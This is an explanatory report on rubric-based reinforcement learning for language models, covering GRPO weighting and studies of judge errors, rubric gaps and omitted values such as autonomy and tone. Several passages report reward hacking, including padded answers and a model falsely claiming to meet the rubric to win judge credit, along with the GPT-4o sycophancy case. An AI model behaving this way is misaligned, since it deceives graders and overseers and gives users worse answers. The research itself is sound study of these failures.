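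A yes-or-no criterion adds points only when the response meets it, and exceeding it adds nothing more. Suppose each unit of effort on x adds 0.0095 points, and the score rises by 0.05 points once y reaches a threshold. Earning 0.05 points through x would take about 5 units of effort. The model will therefore meet the criterion if the threshold is 6 units or lower, counting the 1 unit it must spend anyway, and will otherwise ignore it. A low weight can protect a value that takes little effort to satisfy, such as leaving the decision to the user. It does much less for conciseness, which conflicts with every criterion that asks for more content.

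In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 6,400 chat prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. Some of those rubrics had criteria for conciseness. As the total reward rose, scores on these criteria fell steadily because the model padded its answers with redundant content to meet other criteria. Xia and colleagues then sorted the criteria into five broad groups, such as factual reliability and communication style, and gave every group that appeared in a rubric equal influence on training. The total reward rose about as fast as before, but conciseness scores stayed higher late in training. This suggests that the low weight on conciseness was at least part of the problem.

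### Tiny weights and GRPO

Xia and colleagues trained their model with a common method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and this method can make even a tiny weight matter. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

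The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the job-offer question, and all eight do equally well on the listed criteria. Four of them leave the decision to the user. If a criterion for this adds w to the reward, those four earn r + w and the others earn r. The average is r + w/2 and the standard deviation is w/2. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. The w cancels out, so a weight of 0.01 gives the same signal as a weight of 0.5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which there are two answers and the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

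If the rubric omits the criterion, all eight rewards are equal and the standard deviation is zero. The advantage is then undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. In practice, programmers often add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. (The constant also means that w cannot be arbitrarily small. It has to be well above the constant for the cancellation to work.)

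So when answers tie on everything else, raising a criterion's weight from zero to a tiny amount takes its training signal from nothing to full strength. Without a tie, the tiny weight has little effect. If the other criteria give the rewards a standard deviation of 0.2, a weight of 0.01 shifts an answer's advantage by only about 0.05, compared with a difference of 2 in the tied group.

Exact ties are probably uncommon with a long rubric and a noisy judge. If verdicts changed independently at the 7.3% rate that Hisada and colleagues measured, regrading an answer on ten criteria would change at least one verdict about half the time. GRPO would magnify those accidental differences too. They should average out over many prompts, but they slow learning from a criterion with a small weight.

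Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make training unstable, and that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the denominator. Another method, RLOO, compares each answer with the average of the others, which gives the same result apart from a constant factor. For ordinary yes-or-no rewards, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks the signal by nearly a factor of 3 in groups of eight. In the job-offer example with w = 0.01, it would shrink the advantages from ±1 to ±0.005, a factor of 200, so under these methods a tiny weight is again hardly better than none.

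### The Scale AI experiments

The most detailed evidence on what rubric-based training does to neglected values comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using rubrics from RubricHub. They used 12,519 medical and 19,806 scientific prompts for training and held out another 1,391 and 2,201 for testing. In each field they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, for four main runs.

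A rubric score can rise without a real improvement because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the training. They had the panel grade the same responses with the same rubrics as the training judge to find the judge's errors. They also had the panel's models compare responses without seeing the rubric to find what it left out.

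#### Errors by the training judge

Before training began, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a three-model panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

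The judges mostly gave unearned credit when a response met only part of a criterion, only implied the required content, or made a different claim on the right topic. The rate of unearned credit rose similarly for larger versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak judge on the medical prompts.

Scores on HealthBench, which was not part of the training, followed the same pattern. The medical model with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

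Judge errors can be much cruder than this. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written while seeing the rubric, and then trained it on rubric scores. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75% of its answers to scientific questions for phrases such as those claiming that the answer was correct or met the rubric. One answer earned full marks while claiming to be at least 7,000 words long. When they told the same judge to ignore such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The behaviour almost disappeared when, in the first stage, the larger model instead gave feedback on the smaller model's own answers.

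#### Gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the medical model trained under the strong judge. The panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The panel often reached opposite verdicts on the same pair of responses with and without the rubric. A majority named a winner both ways in 432 of 500 cases. In 304 of these (70%), the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

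The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table gives their average ratings before and after training, along with the changes on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
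| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness was the only quality that clearly improved. The pattern was the same on HealthBench, but the losses were smaller. The model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them, so the better balance that Mahmoud and colleagues note in those rubrics can't explain the smaller losses in these ratings. The questions themselves must have prompted different answers. The trained model's responses grew to 1.7 times their original length on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the first set.

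Rubric-free judges also preferred the original model in the other three runs. The trained model came closest in science with the strong judge, where it won 37.6% of comparisons. Overall ratings fell more with the weak judge, by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science, than with the strong one, by 0.95 and 0.31.

#### Rewarding presence more than absence

Mahmoud and colleagues think the explanation is what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something, held 90.2% of the weight. Most of these rewarded facts, and the rest rewarded things like disclaimers or a clear style. Absence-based criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content, held 8.6%, and the remaining criteria fitted neither class. In HealthBench, presence-based criteria held 76.1% of the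 weight and absence-based criteria held 22.5%.

The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can easily list the facts a good answer should contain but can't list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's responses across training and found that responses that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of their claims that were false was no higher (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to have come from making more claims.

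Factual correctness did receive some weight, however. Criteria that asked the judge to verify it held 3.6% of the total, and constraints, such as a ban on inventing eligibility rules, held another 5.0%. The drop in correctness is therefore evidence about low weights as well as missing criteria. After training, responses met slightly more of the correctness criteria (39.1%, up from 36.2%), although the rubric-free judges rated them as less accurate.

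#### How far the result can be trusted

Presence-based criteria correlate with lower quality, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on better-balanced rubrics, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also trained each combination of field and judge only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the results.

All the judges were models. The panel's verdicts on single criteria matched those of medical and scientific experts reasonably well, but no people checked the overall preferences behind the 78.4%. The instructions for the rubric-free judges may also have raised that figure. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which matches the difference between the trained and original models quite closely.

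*Rubric Dropout* (2026), a later study of judge errors, points out that a judge with a fixed bias cannot make a quality curve fall while the training reward rises, because the bias shifts every point by the same amount. A dislike of long answers, however, would lower the scores more and more as training went on, because the answers nearly tripled in length. The drop in conciseness is hard to doubt, but the size of the drop in overall quality depends on how much readers mind the length.

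### A replication with another explanation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with newer models, different judges and three training runs per method. The models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics. Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the original model in 66% of pairs and another in 94%.

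In a repeat of the training, the consensus score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, and to 23.8 by step 300.

An experiment run before training shows how an omission affects the reward. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had the training judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Because the rubrics had no criterion against unjustified high-risk tests, recommending one changed the reward by only 0.3 points, less than the roughly 1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. But deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, even though the rubrics did have criteria for what to include.

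The paper attributes the problem to the compensatory weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing the crucial decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the judge combined them.

| Training method | Score on consensus criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 |
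| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, all of which must hold for credit | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |

Combining the criteria differently recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. Shortening the answers or changing the weights recovered almost none of it. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored the score only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

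Adding up verdicts accounts for part of the damage, but most of the loss remained even when the judge gave a single overall score, with nothing to add up. In another version, the researchers rewrote the criteria as one combined requirement, so that easy points could not make up for failures on other criteria, and the score still reached only 36.9. In that version, however, about two-thirds of the groups of answers had identical rewards, which left GRPO with little to learn from. Missing criteria are a plausible cause of the remaining loss, and the finding that new weights made no difference fits that explanation, but the experiment does not establish it.

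### When omitted qualities survive

In the same study, the damage varied greatly by field. The table shows how appropriateness, which the researchers scored separately from the training reward, changed after training with a weighted sum, and how often two judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The appropriateness figures come from separate samples of 200 prompts per field.

| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original |
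|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

In writing, appropriateness improved even though the rubric did not directly reward it, and both judges almost always preferred the trained model. In dialogue, appropriateness fell, but the judges still tended to prefer the trained model. In science, two capable models judged the same responses and reached opposite conclusions, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge.

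The difference is partly due to how easily a model can earn points without substance. Naming an item without analysing it earned 32% as much as adding real content in medicine, but nothing measurable in science or writing. A scientific criterion might ask for a derivation, which a model cannot supply by mentioning the topic. The researchers have no firm explanation for why writing improved, but suggest that models trained on it may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

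In some cases, training also preserved or improved abilities that no rubric measured. Training on science rubrics raised scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 41.1 to 44.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 42.9 to 49.8 for Qwen3-8B. Training on medical rubrics lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2 to 62.6 and left Qwen3-8B's almost unchanged. A positive effective weight would produce gains like those on GPQA Diamond, since a model that reasons better about science is likely to do better on both the rubric and the multiple-choice questions.

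A model can end up better than it began even when training on a rubric harms some aspect of its quality. In Xia and colleagues' chat experiment, the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8%, then averaged 67.4% over the last third of training. Conciseness suffered throughout, but improvements in other areas outweighed that loss on this benchmark.

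## Which values tend to be left out, and why

The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used gave about 90% of their weight to things a response should contain, probably because authors can list useful facts more easily than possible faults. Practical considerations of this kind also affect which values get onto a rubric at all. A proposed criterion usually has to pass five filters:

- Someone has to think of it.
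- A judge has to be able to check it in a single response.
- Different judges have to reach the same verdict on it.
- The other authors have to accept it.
- It has to separate good responses from bad ones.

If a criterion had an 80% chance of passing each filter, independently of the others, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing all five.

### The filters in a documented protocol

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, describe their filters in unusual detail. RubricBench is a set of 1,147 pairs of responses for testing AI judges, with a human-written rubric for each pair. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, all with experience of evaluating language technology. They worked in four steps:

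1. Two annotators independently wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request, without seeing any responses. They could include requirements that the request only implied. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, implies rest breaks and accessible routes.
2. A senior reviewer merged the two lists, keeping only the criteria on which there was consensus and removing any that were subjective, ambiguous or non-essential.
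3. A further check removed overlaps and contradictions, and confirmed that every criterion was tied to the request.
4. Spot checks on safety and reasoning tasks, using responses from other models, tested whether the criteria still separated good answers from bad.

Most of the finished rubrics have 4 to 6 criteria.

Annotators who write a rubric before seeing the responses can't tailor it to an answer they already like. But some values come to mind only when an annotator reads a response that violates them. Someone writing the job-offer rubric might not think of "Leaves the decision to the user" until they read response A, which tells the user what to do.

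Removing subjective criteria reduces noise. Suppose a 10-point rubric has a 2-point criterion on which the verdicts are no better than coin flips. Two equally good responses would get different verdicts half the time, and one would then score 2 points higher by chance.

A reviewer who merges the lists can also catch contradictions, such as the HealthBench rubric that both awarded and deducted points for the same advice. Testing criteria on real responses shows which ones every response meets. These criteria each require a call to the judge but don't change the ranking. However, the same test would count against a criterion that every current model fails, even if the failure matters.

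Judges that use the finished rubrics match human preferences far more often than judges that write their own. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria put verifiability ahead of nuance, which may not suit creative writing. In describing the protocol, they also explain the filters without saying how many criteria the reviewers removed.

The table lists four values that seem especially likely to fall at one of the filters, with a sample criterion for the job-offer question.

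| Value | Sample criterion | Filter most likely to remove it | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Sounds warm and natural" | Judges agree on it | Measurements of agreement, plus a few rubrics |
| User autonomy | "Leaves the decision to the user" | Someone thinks of it | Mostly argument |
| Minority perspectives | "Treats caring for a parent at home as a possible duty" | Co-authors accept it | Mostly argument, plus counts from one benchmark |
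| Long-term effects | "Leaves the user satisfied with the decision a year later" | A judge can check it in one response | Argument, plus one company's account |

### Tone

Two judges can easily disagree about whether a reply sounds warm or scripted. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows how much a comparison can depend on such criteria. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. School students wrote six of the essays, and four language models, instructed to write at elementary, middle or high-school level, wrote the other 24.

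The AI essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Spelling and related conventions accounted for 4.72 points of the gap and a register suited to the genre for 3.47, together 44.7% of it. All 72 ratings of AI essays reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 did for register.

The students did best, or tied for best, on natural phrasing and two kinds of creativity. The readers agreed poorly on all three. In the table, agreement is the reliability of the three readers' average score, where 1 is perfect.

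| Criterion | Points available | Student essays | AI essays | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | 0.23 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Creative wording or style | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Whole rubric | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | 0.82 |

A reviewer who followed RubricBench's protocol would probably remove those three criteria. Without them, the published averages would be 67.05 of the remaining 75 points (89%) for the AI essays and 43.72 (58%) for the student essays. The gap would grow from 18 percentage points to 31.

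The low agreement may also mean that the readers had no shared standard. On natural phrasing, one reader rated every model above the students and another rated the students above every model, so the students' higher average does not reflect a view the whole panel shared. The scales may be part of the problem. The rubric gave exact error rates for spelling but described only scores of 0 and 10 for creative content. With clearer definitions, the readers might have agreed more.

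The study is small, and the readers helped design the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from AI. They also guessed the source of each essay as they scored it. Since the three criteria were on this rubric, the results show what an agreement filter would remove, not what an author left out. One hint of a real omission is that the readers had to add both creativity criteria themselves when they adapted an official Korean framework for argumentative writing.

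AI judges show a similar pattern in medicine. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 questions about women's health, using the same 23 criteria for every question. It measured agreement between two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.641 for following instructions and 0.501 for completeness, but only 0.285 for communication. A filter that removes criteria on which judges disagree would therefore be more likely to remove those for communication than those for following instructions or completeness.

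WHBench also appears to leave tone out. Maurya and colleagues introduce the benchmark with a patient who asks whether she can have a COVID-19 vaccine before starting IVF. A good answer, they write, needs sensitivity to the anxiety that surrounds fertility treatment. Yet none of the 23 criteria, going by their titles, checks for this. The three communication criteria cover how certain the response sounds, how it handles changing evidence and whether it contradicts itself. (The judge also had a clinical checklist for each question, which might fill the gap in some cases.)

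Other benchmarks do include tone. HealthBench has a small category for communication quality. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon benchmark for AI agents that book appointments and manage prescriptions, includes conversational quality as one of its six dimensions.

### User autonomy

In the job-offer case, the user asks whether to accept the job. A rubric author working from that request will naturally write "Gives a clear recommendation" and may never think of a conflicting criterion such as "Leaves the decision to the user", even though a judge can easily check it in a single response.

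Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) started *HumanAgencyBench* from a value, human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their own future deliberately through action. They tested 25 models on six behaviours that support it. For each behaviour, a language model generated 500 user messages. A judge model then started each response at 10 points and subtracted points for listed faults. In early trials, deducting points had worked better than awarding them.

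| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | An open-ended question with crucial information missing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice between an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, and an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
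| Defer important decisions | A request to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A request for help with a question without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the model become a partner or take on a professional role | 33.0% |

Deferring important decisions to the user is the closest to the job-offer case. Developer averages ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic's models to 17.8% for xAI's, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. The typical response hesitated, then ended with a recommendation. These scores describe behaviour under pressure. In early trials the models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added reasons why the model should decide, such as the user's stress.

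Two judge models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed closely on the criterion of deferring decisions, scoring 0.927 where 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed less about agency in general. Across all six behaviours, the agreement between 468 crowdworkers and the average of the other raters was only 0.320. An agreement filter might therefore keep this criterion when the judges are models but remove it when they are people.

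RubricBench's check that every criterion is tied to the request could also remove a criterion for leaving major decisions to the user. In HumanAgencyBench's tests, the user explicitly asks the model to decide, so a response that declines does not do what the user asked. To keep the criterion, a reviewer would have to treat the user's control over the decision as an implied requirement, like the rest breaks on the walking tour.

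Some general rubrics cover parts of autonomy. In one RubricBench example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the missing information, while a model-written rubric rewards calculating with an assumed rate. HealthBench's context-awareness category also includes seeking missing details.

Criteria about who makes the decision are harder to find. Judging by their titles, none of WHBench's 23 criteria is about the patient's choice, although its questions include contraceptive counselling and the choice between IVF and natural conception. The closest is a criterion for follow-up and alternatives, which Maurya and colleagues connect with shared decision-making. They also told the models not to ask clarifying questions. None of PatientAgentBench's six dimensions is named after autonomy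 either, but some of its 102 criteria could cover it.

The claim that general rubrics tend to omit autonomy rests mainly on argument. Sturgeon and colleagues lend it some support. They knew of no established benchmark for asking clarifying questions, and they believed that nobody had fully described deferring important decisions as a behaviour of AI assistants. Specialised benchmarks have continued to appear, such as *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when AI agents should ask before acting. But these benchmarks don't show how often general rubrics include the same criteria. Only a count across many rubrics would show that.

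### Minority perspectives

Some people would consider it a duty to care for an ill parent at home, even if it meant giving up a career. A judge could easily check whether a response to the job-offer question allows for this view. But if few rubric authors hold it, few will write a criterion for it, and a consensus rule will remove that criterion.

The table shows how often a given criterion reaches the rubric under different rules, assuming that each author works independently and has the same chance of writing it.

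| Share of authors who would write it | Both of two authors must include it | Three of five authors must include it | Any one of five authors can include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 41% |
| 20% | 4% | 6% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | almost 100% |

Adding authors makes a minority criterion much more likely to be included when one author is enough to include it, but hardly more likely when a majority has to agree. Requiring two authors to agree also removes three-quarters of the criteria that half of all authors would write. The actual figures would differ, because real reviewers can use their judgment and one author can persuade another. The calculation also assumes that authors come from a varied population. If they share a profession and a background, the chance that any of them thinks of the criterion may be close to zero.

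The difficulty grows with the number of users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its statement about a ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025, that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users across every culture. A rubric used in training helps to set such a default.

Two of WHBench's 23 criteria deal with health equity. One checks whether a response considers social determinants of health, such as money, insurance and barriers to care. The other checks for inclusive language and the absence of bias. Together they carry 6 of the 92 positive points. Maurya and colleagues believe the two criteria are the first dedicated equity dimension in a medical benchmark for language models.

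The WHBench paper also states that HealthBench has no health equity criteria, but gives no count to support this. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe MEDIC (2024), an earlier set of medical evaluations, as covering bias along with reasoning and safety. So whether WHBench is the first depends on what counts as a dedicated dimension.

Models passed the bias criterion 78.0% to 92.9% of the time, but the criterion on social determinants only 0.7% to 19.1% of the time. Maurya and colleagues call this a universal blind spot, but part of the result comes from the study's design. The criterion applies to every question, including one about whether heat from a laptop affects fertility, and the judge must fail any response that doesn't clearly meet it. Only four of the 47 questions were written to test for gaps in health equity. A model that discussed social determinants in those four answers and nowhere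 else would pass 8.5% of the time, which is within the reported range.

Other filters would also make these criteria less likely to survive. Equity had the lowest chance-corrected agreement between the two judges of any category, with a kappa of 0.153. The judges gave the same verdict 91.7% of the time, but the verdicts were so lopsided that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. A criterion that nearly every response fails also does little to separate good answers from bad. The criterion on social determinants passed all the filters but has a low weight, so failing it lowers the final score by 3.3 percentage points.

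Equity criteria don't cover every minority perspective. A criterion about insurance, for example, doesn't address a moral or religious view. Rubric writers can cover more values by starting from a list of them, as Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026) did for Chinese culture in *ABench*. They derived 158 values from official frameworks and sociological literature, and graduate students in political theory wrote 2,895 questions to test these values. A language model then wrote weighted criteria for each question, based on a reference answer.

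With this method, a value can be included even if nobody thinks of it while reading a request. But the list of values depends on its source documents, and a dissenting group would probably write a different one. ABench also requires each reference answer to take a firm stance, so a response that expressed a minority view on a disputed value could lose points even though the value is on the list.

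The claim that general rubrics leave out minority perspectives rests on the effect of consensus rules and on experience with one benchmark that added equity on purpose. No count of those perspectives across general rubrics supports it.

### Long-term effects

A judge can't check a criterion like "Leaves the user satisfied with the decision a year later", because the evidence doesn't exist when the judge reads the response. Even after a year, if the user had taken a job and was happy, nobody would know how things would have gone after a different answer. To find out, researchers would have to give different answers to many comparable users and follow them all. Training also makes waiting impractical, because the algorithm needs a reward for each response before it can continue.

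Some effects also build up over many conversations. A person who receives a hundred reassuring answers might become dependent on reassurance, even though each answer may be harmless on its own. A judge who sees the answers one at a time could give full marks to all of them.

The best-documented case involves a model's reward signals and launch tests rather than a rubric. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

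The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a criterion to a rubric likewise reduces the influence of the existing ones.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the update covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It also ran a trial with a small number of users, recording their ratings, their preferences between responses and how they used the model. None of these tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

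Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' unease was subjective and hard to verify, much like the criteria that RubricBench's reviewers remove.

Sycophancy is visible in a single response, and the sycophancy evaluations OpenAI added to its launch process can catch flattery. But they don't show what happens to someone who returns every day. OpenAI acknowledged this wider problem in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

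*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in real-world use of language models. It cites a 2025 paper by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. If that finding holds widely, a rubric that rewards persuasive advice could give high scores to advice that does people no good.

Rubric authors can also score features of a response that they expect to matter later. HumanAgencyBench's social-boundaries test does this for emotional dependence by deducting points if a response agrees to a close relationship or fails to mention the danger of dependence. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94%, while its Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. The test detected a large change between versions, but it can't show whether users became more dependent.

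Sturgeon and colleagues expect agency to depend on longer interactions too, and recommend randomised trials to test whether behaviour such as encouraging learning has the intended effect. PatientAgentBench scores whole conversations rather than single responses, but its patients are simulated, so there are no outcomes to measure after the conversation ends.

A single response can't reveal a delayed outcome because the outcome hasn't happened yet, so this point doesn't depend on a count of rubrics. OpenAI's account shows how often rubrics include a reasonable substitute for only one set of launch tests.

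### When a missing criterion is not a fault

Omitting a criterion gives it a weight of zero, which is sometimes right. Someone who asks how many kilometres are in ten miles has no decision or long-term interest at stake, so RubricBench's reviewers would be right to remove an autonomy criterion from that question's rubric as non-essential.

Even where a value is relevant, people may reasonably disagree about whether to reward it. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that an experienced user may know a question is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, and that some policy experts favour nudging people towards particular choices. Adding "Leaves the decision to the user" to every rubric would impose one view on these matters, as does leaving it out.

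A developer may also leave a value out because a separate policy or test covers it. A rubric for the quality of medical explanations, for example, need not repeat a safety test for dangerous requests. Sturgeon and colleagues kept safety out of their test of value manipulation by choosing harmless but unusual values, so that the scores would not depend on the models' safety filters.

This defence holds only if the separate safeguard works. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, and the company had been discussing the risk for some time, but neither prevented the launch. A developer who omits a value on these grounds should be able to name the test that covers it. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy.

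## Why an omission is harder to notice than a low weight

A developer can name the test that covers an omitted value only after noticing that the rubric omits it. The argument that this is harder than noticing a low weight has four premises:

1. A low weight leaves a line that someone can read, and an omission leaves none.
2. The formula divides by the points available, so a rubric with gaps still awards 100%.
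3. The usual checks on a rubric's quality examine only the criteria on the list.
4. People who see a list underestimate what it lacks.

### What a low weight leaves behind

Suppose the job-offer rubric gave 1 point for "Leaves the decision to the user" and 4 for "Discusses the financial factors". A reader could ask whether the first should count for only a quarter as much as the second. In a longer rubric, a program could sort the criteria by weight and list those with the lowest weights.

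Grading adds to this trail. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric makes the judge explain every verdict. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, stores the evidence behind each verdict, so a reader can trace a score back to what the agent did. A 1-point criterion leaves the same kind of record as a 10-point one, but a value omitted from the rubric leaves none, however many responses the judge grades.

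### Full marks from an incomplete rubric

The score doesn't reveal the omission either. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) works through a rubric with four criteria, weighted 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. A response that misses only the third scores 0.75. If that criterion had a weight of only 0.05, the same response would score 0.75/0.80, or 0.94, and the verdicts would still show one criterion as not met. If the rubric left the criterion out, the response would score 1.00 with every criterion met.

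The example illustrates the "coverage score" in *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses 65 questions about AI research to grade AI systems that search the web and write research reports. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that this score is the ordinary rubric score for yes-or-no criteria.

OpenAI's Deep Research had a coverage score of 0.70, meaning that its reports covered 70% of what was on the rubrics' lists, by weight. A reader could easily take the name to mean that they covered 70% of everything that mattered. If the lists held only 80% of what mattered, the true figure would be 0.56 if the reports got nothing right on the remainder, and 0.76 if they got everything right. The coverage score does not measure the coverage of the rubric itself, which is the share of the relevant values that at least one criterion checks.

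*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark of about 21,400 research questions with around 7.5 criteria each. It calls the share of criteria an answer meets a measure of "structured answer completeness". But an answer could meet all of them and still leave out something a researcher needed.

To guard against omissions, Xu and colleagues had experts check the source material for missing insights before anyone wrote criteria, and later had each rubric reviewed for completeness. But the paper gives no figures from that review, and the review's result does not count toward the score.

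Xu and colleagues also measured citations separately, and their results show how little a reader can learn about other qualities from the coverage score. OpenAI's Deep Research had the highest coverage score of the seven systems but gave a source for only 34% of its factual claims. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro gave one for 68% and had a coverage score of 0.47. They suggest that valuable insights on frontier questions may come from synthesis that no single source supports, so Deep Research's low citation rate may not be a serious fault. But a reader who saw only the coverage scores would not know the rate was low.

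### Checks that stay on the list

Researchers usually test a rubric by checking whether judges agree and whether the results hold when the weights change. Both tests use only the criteria that the author wrote down.

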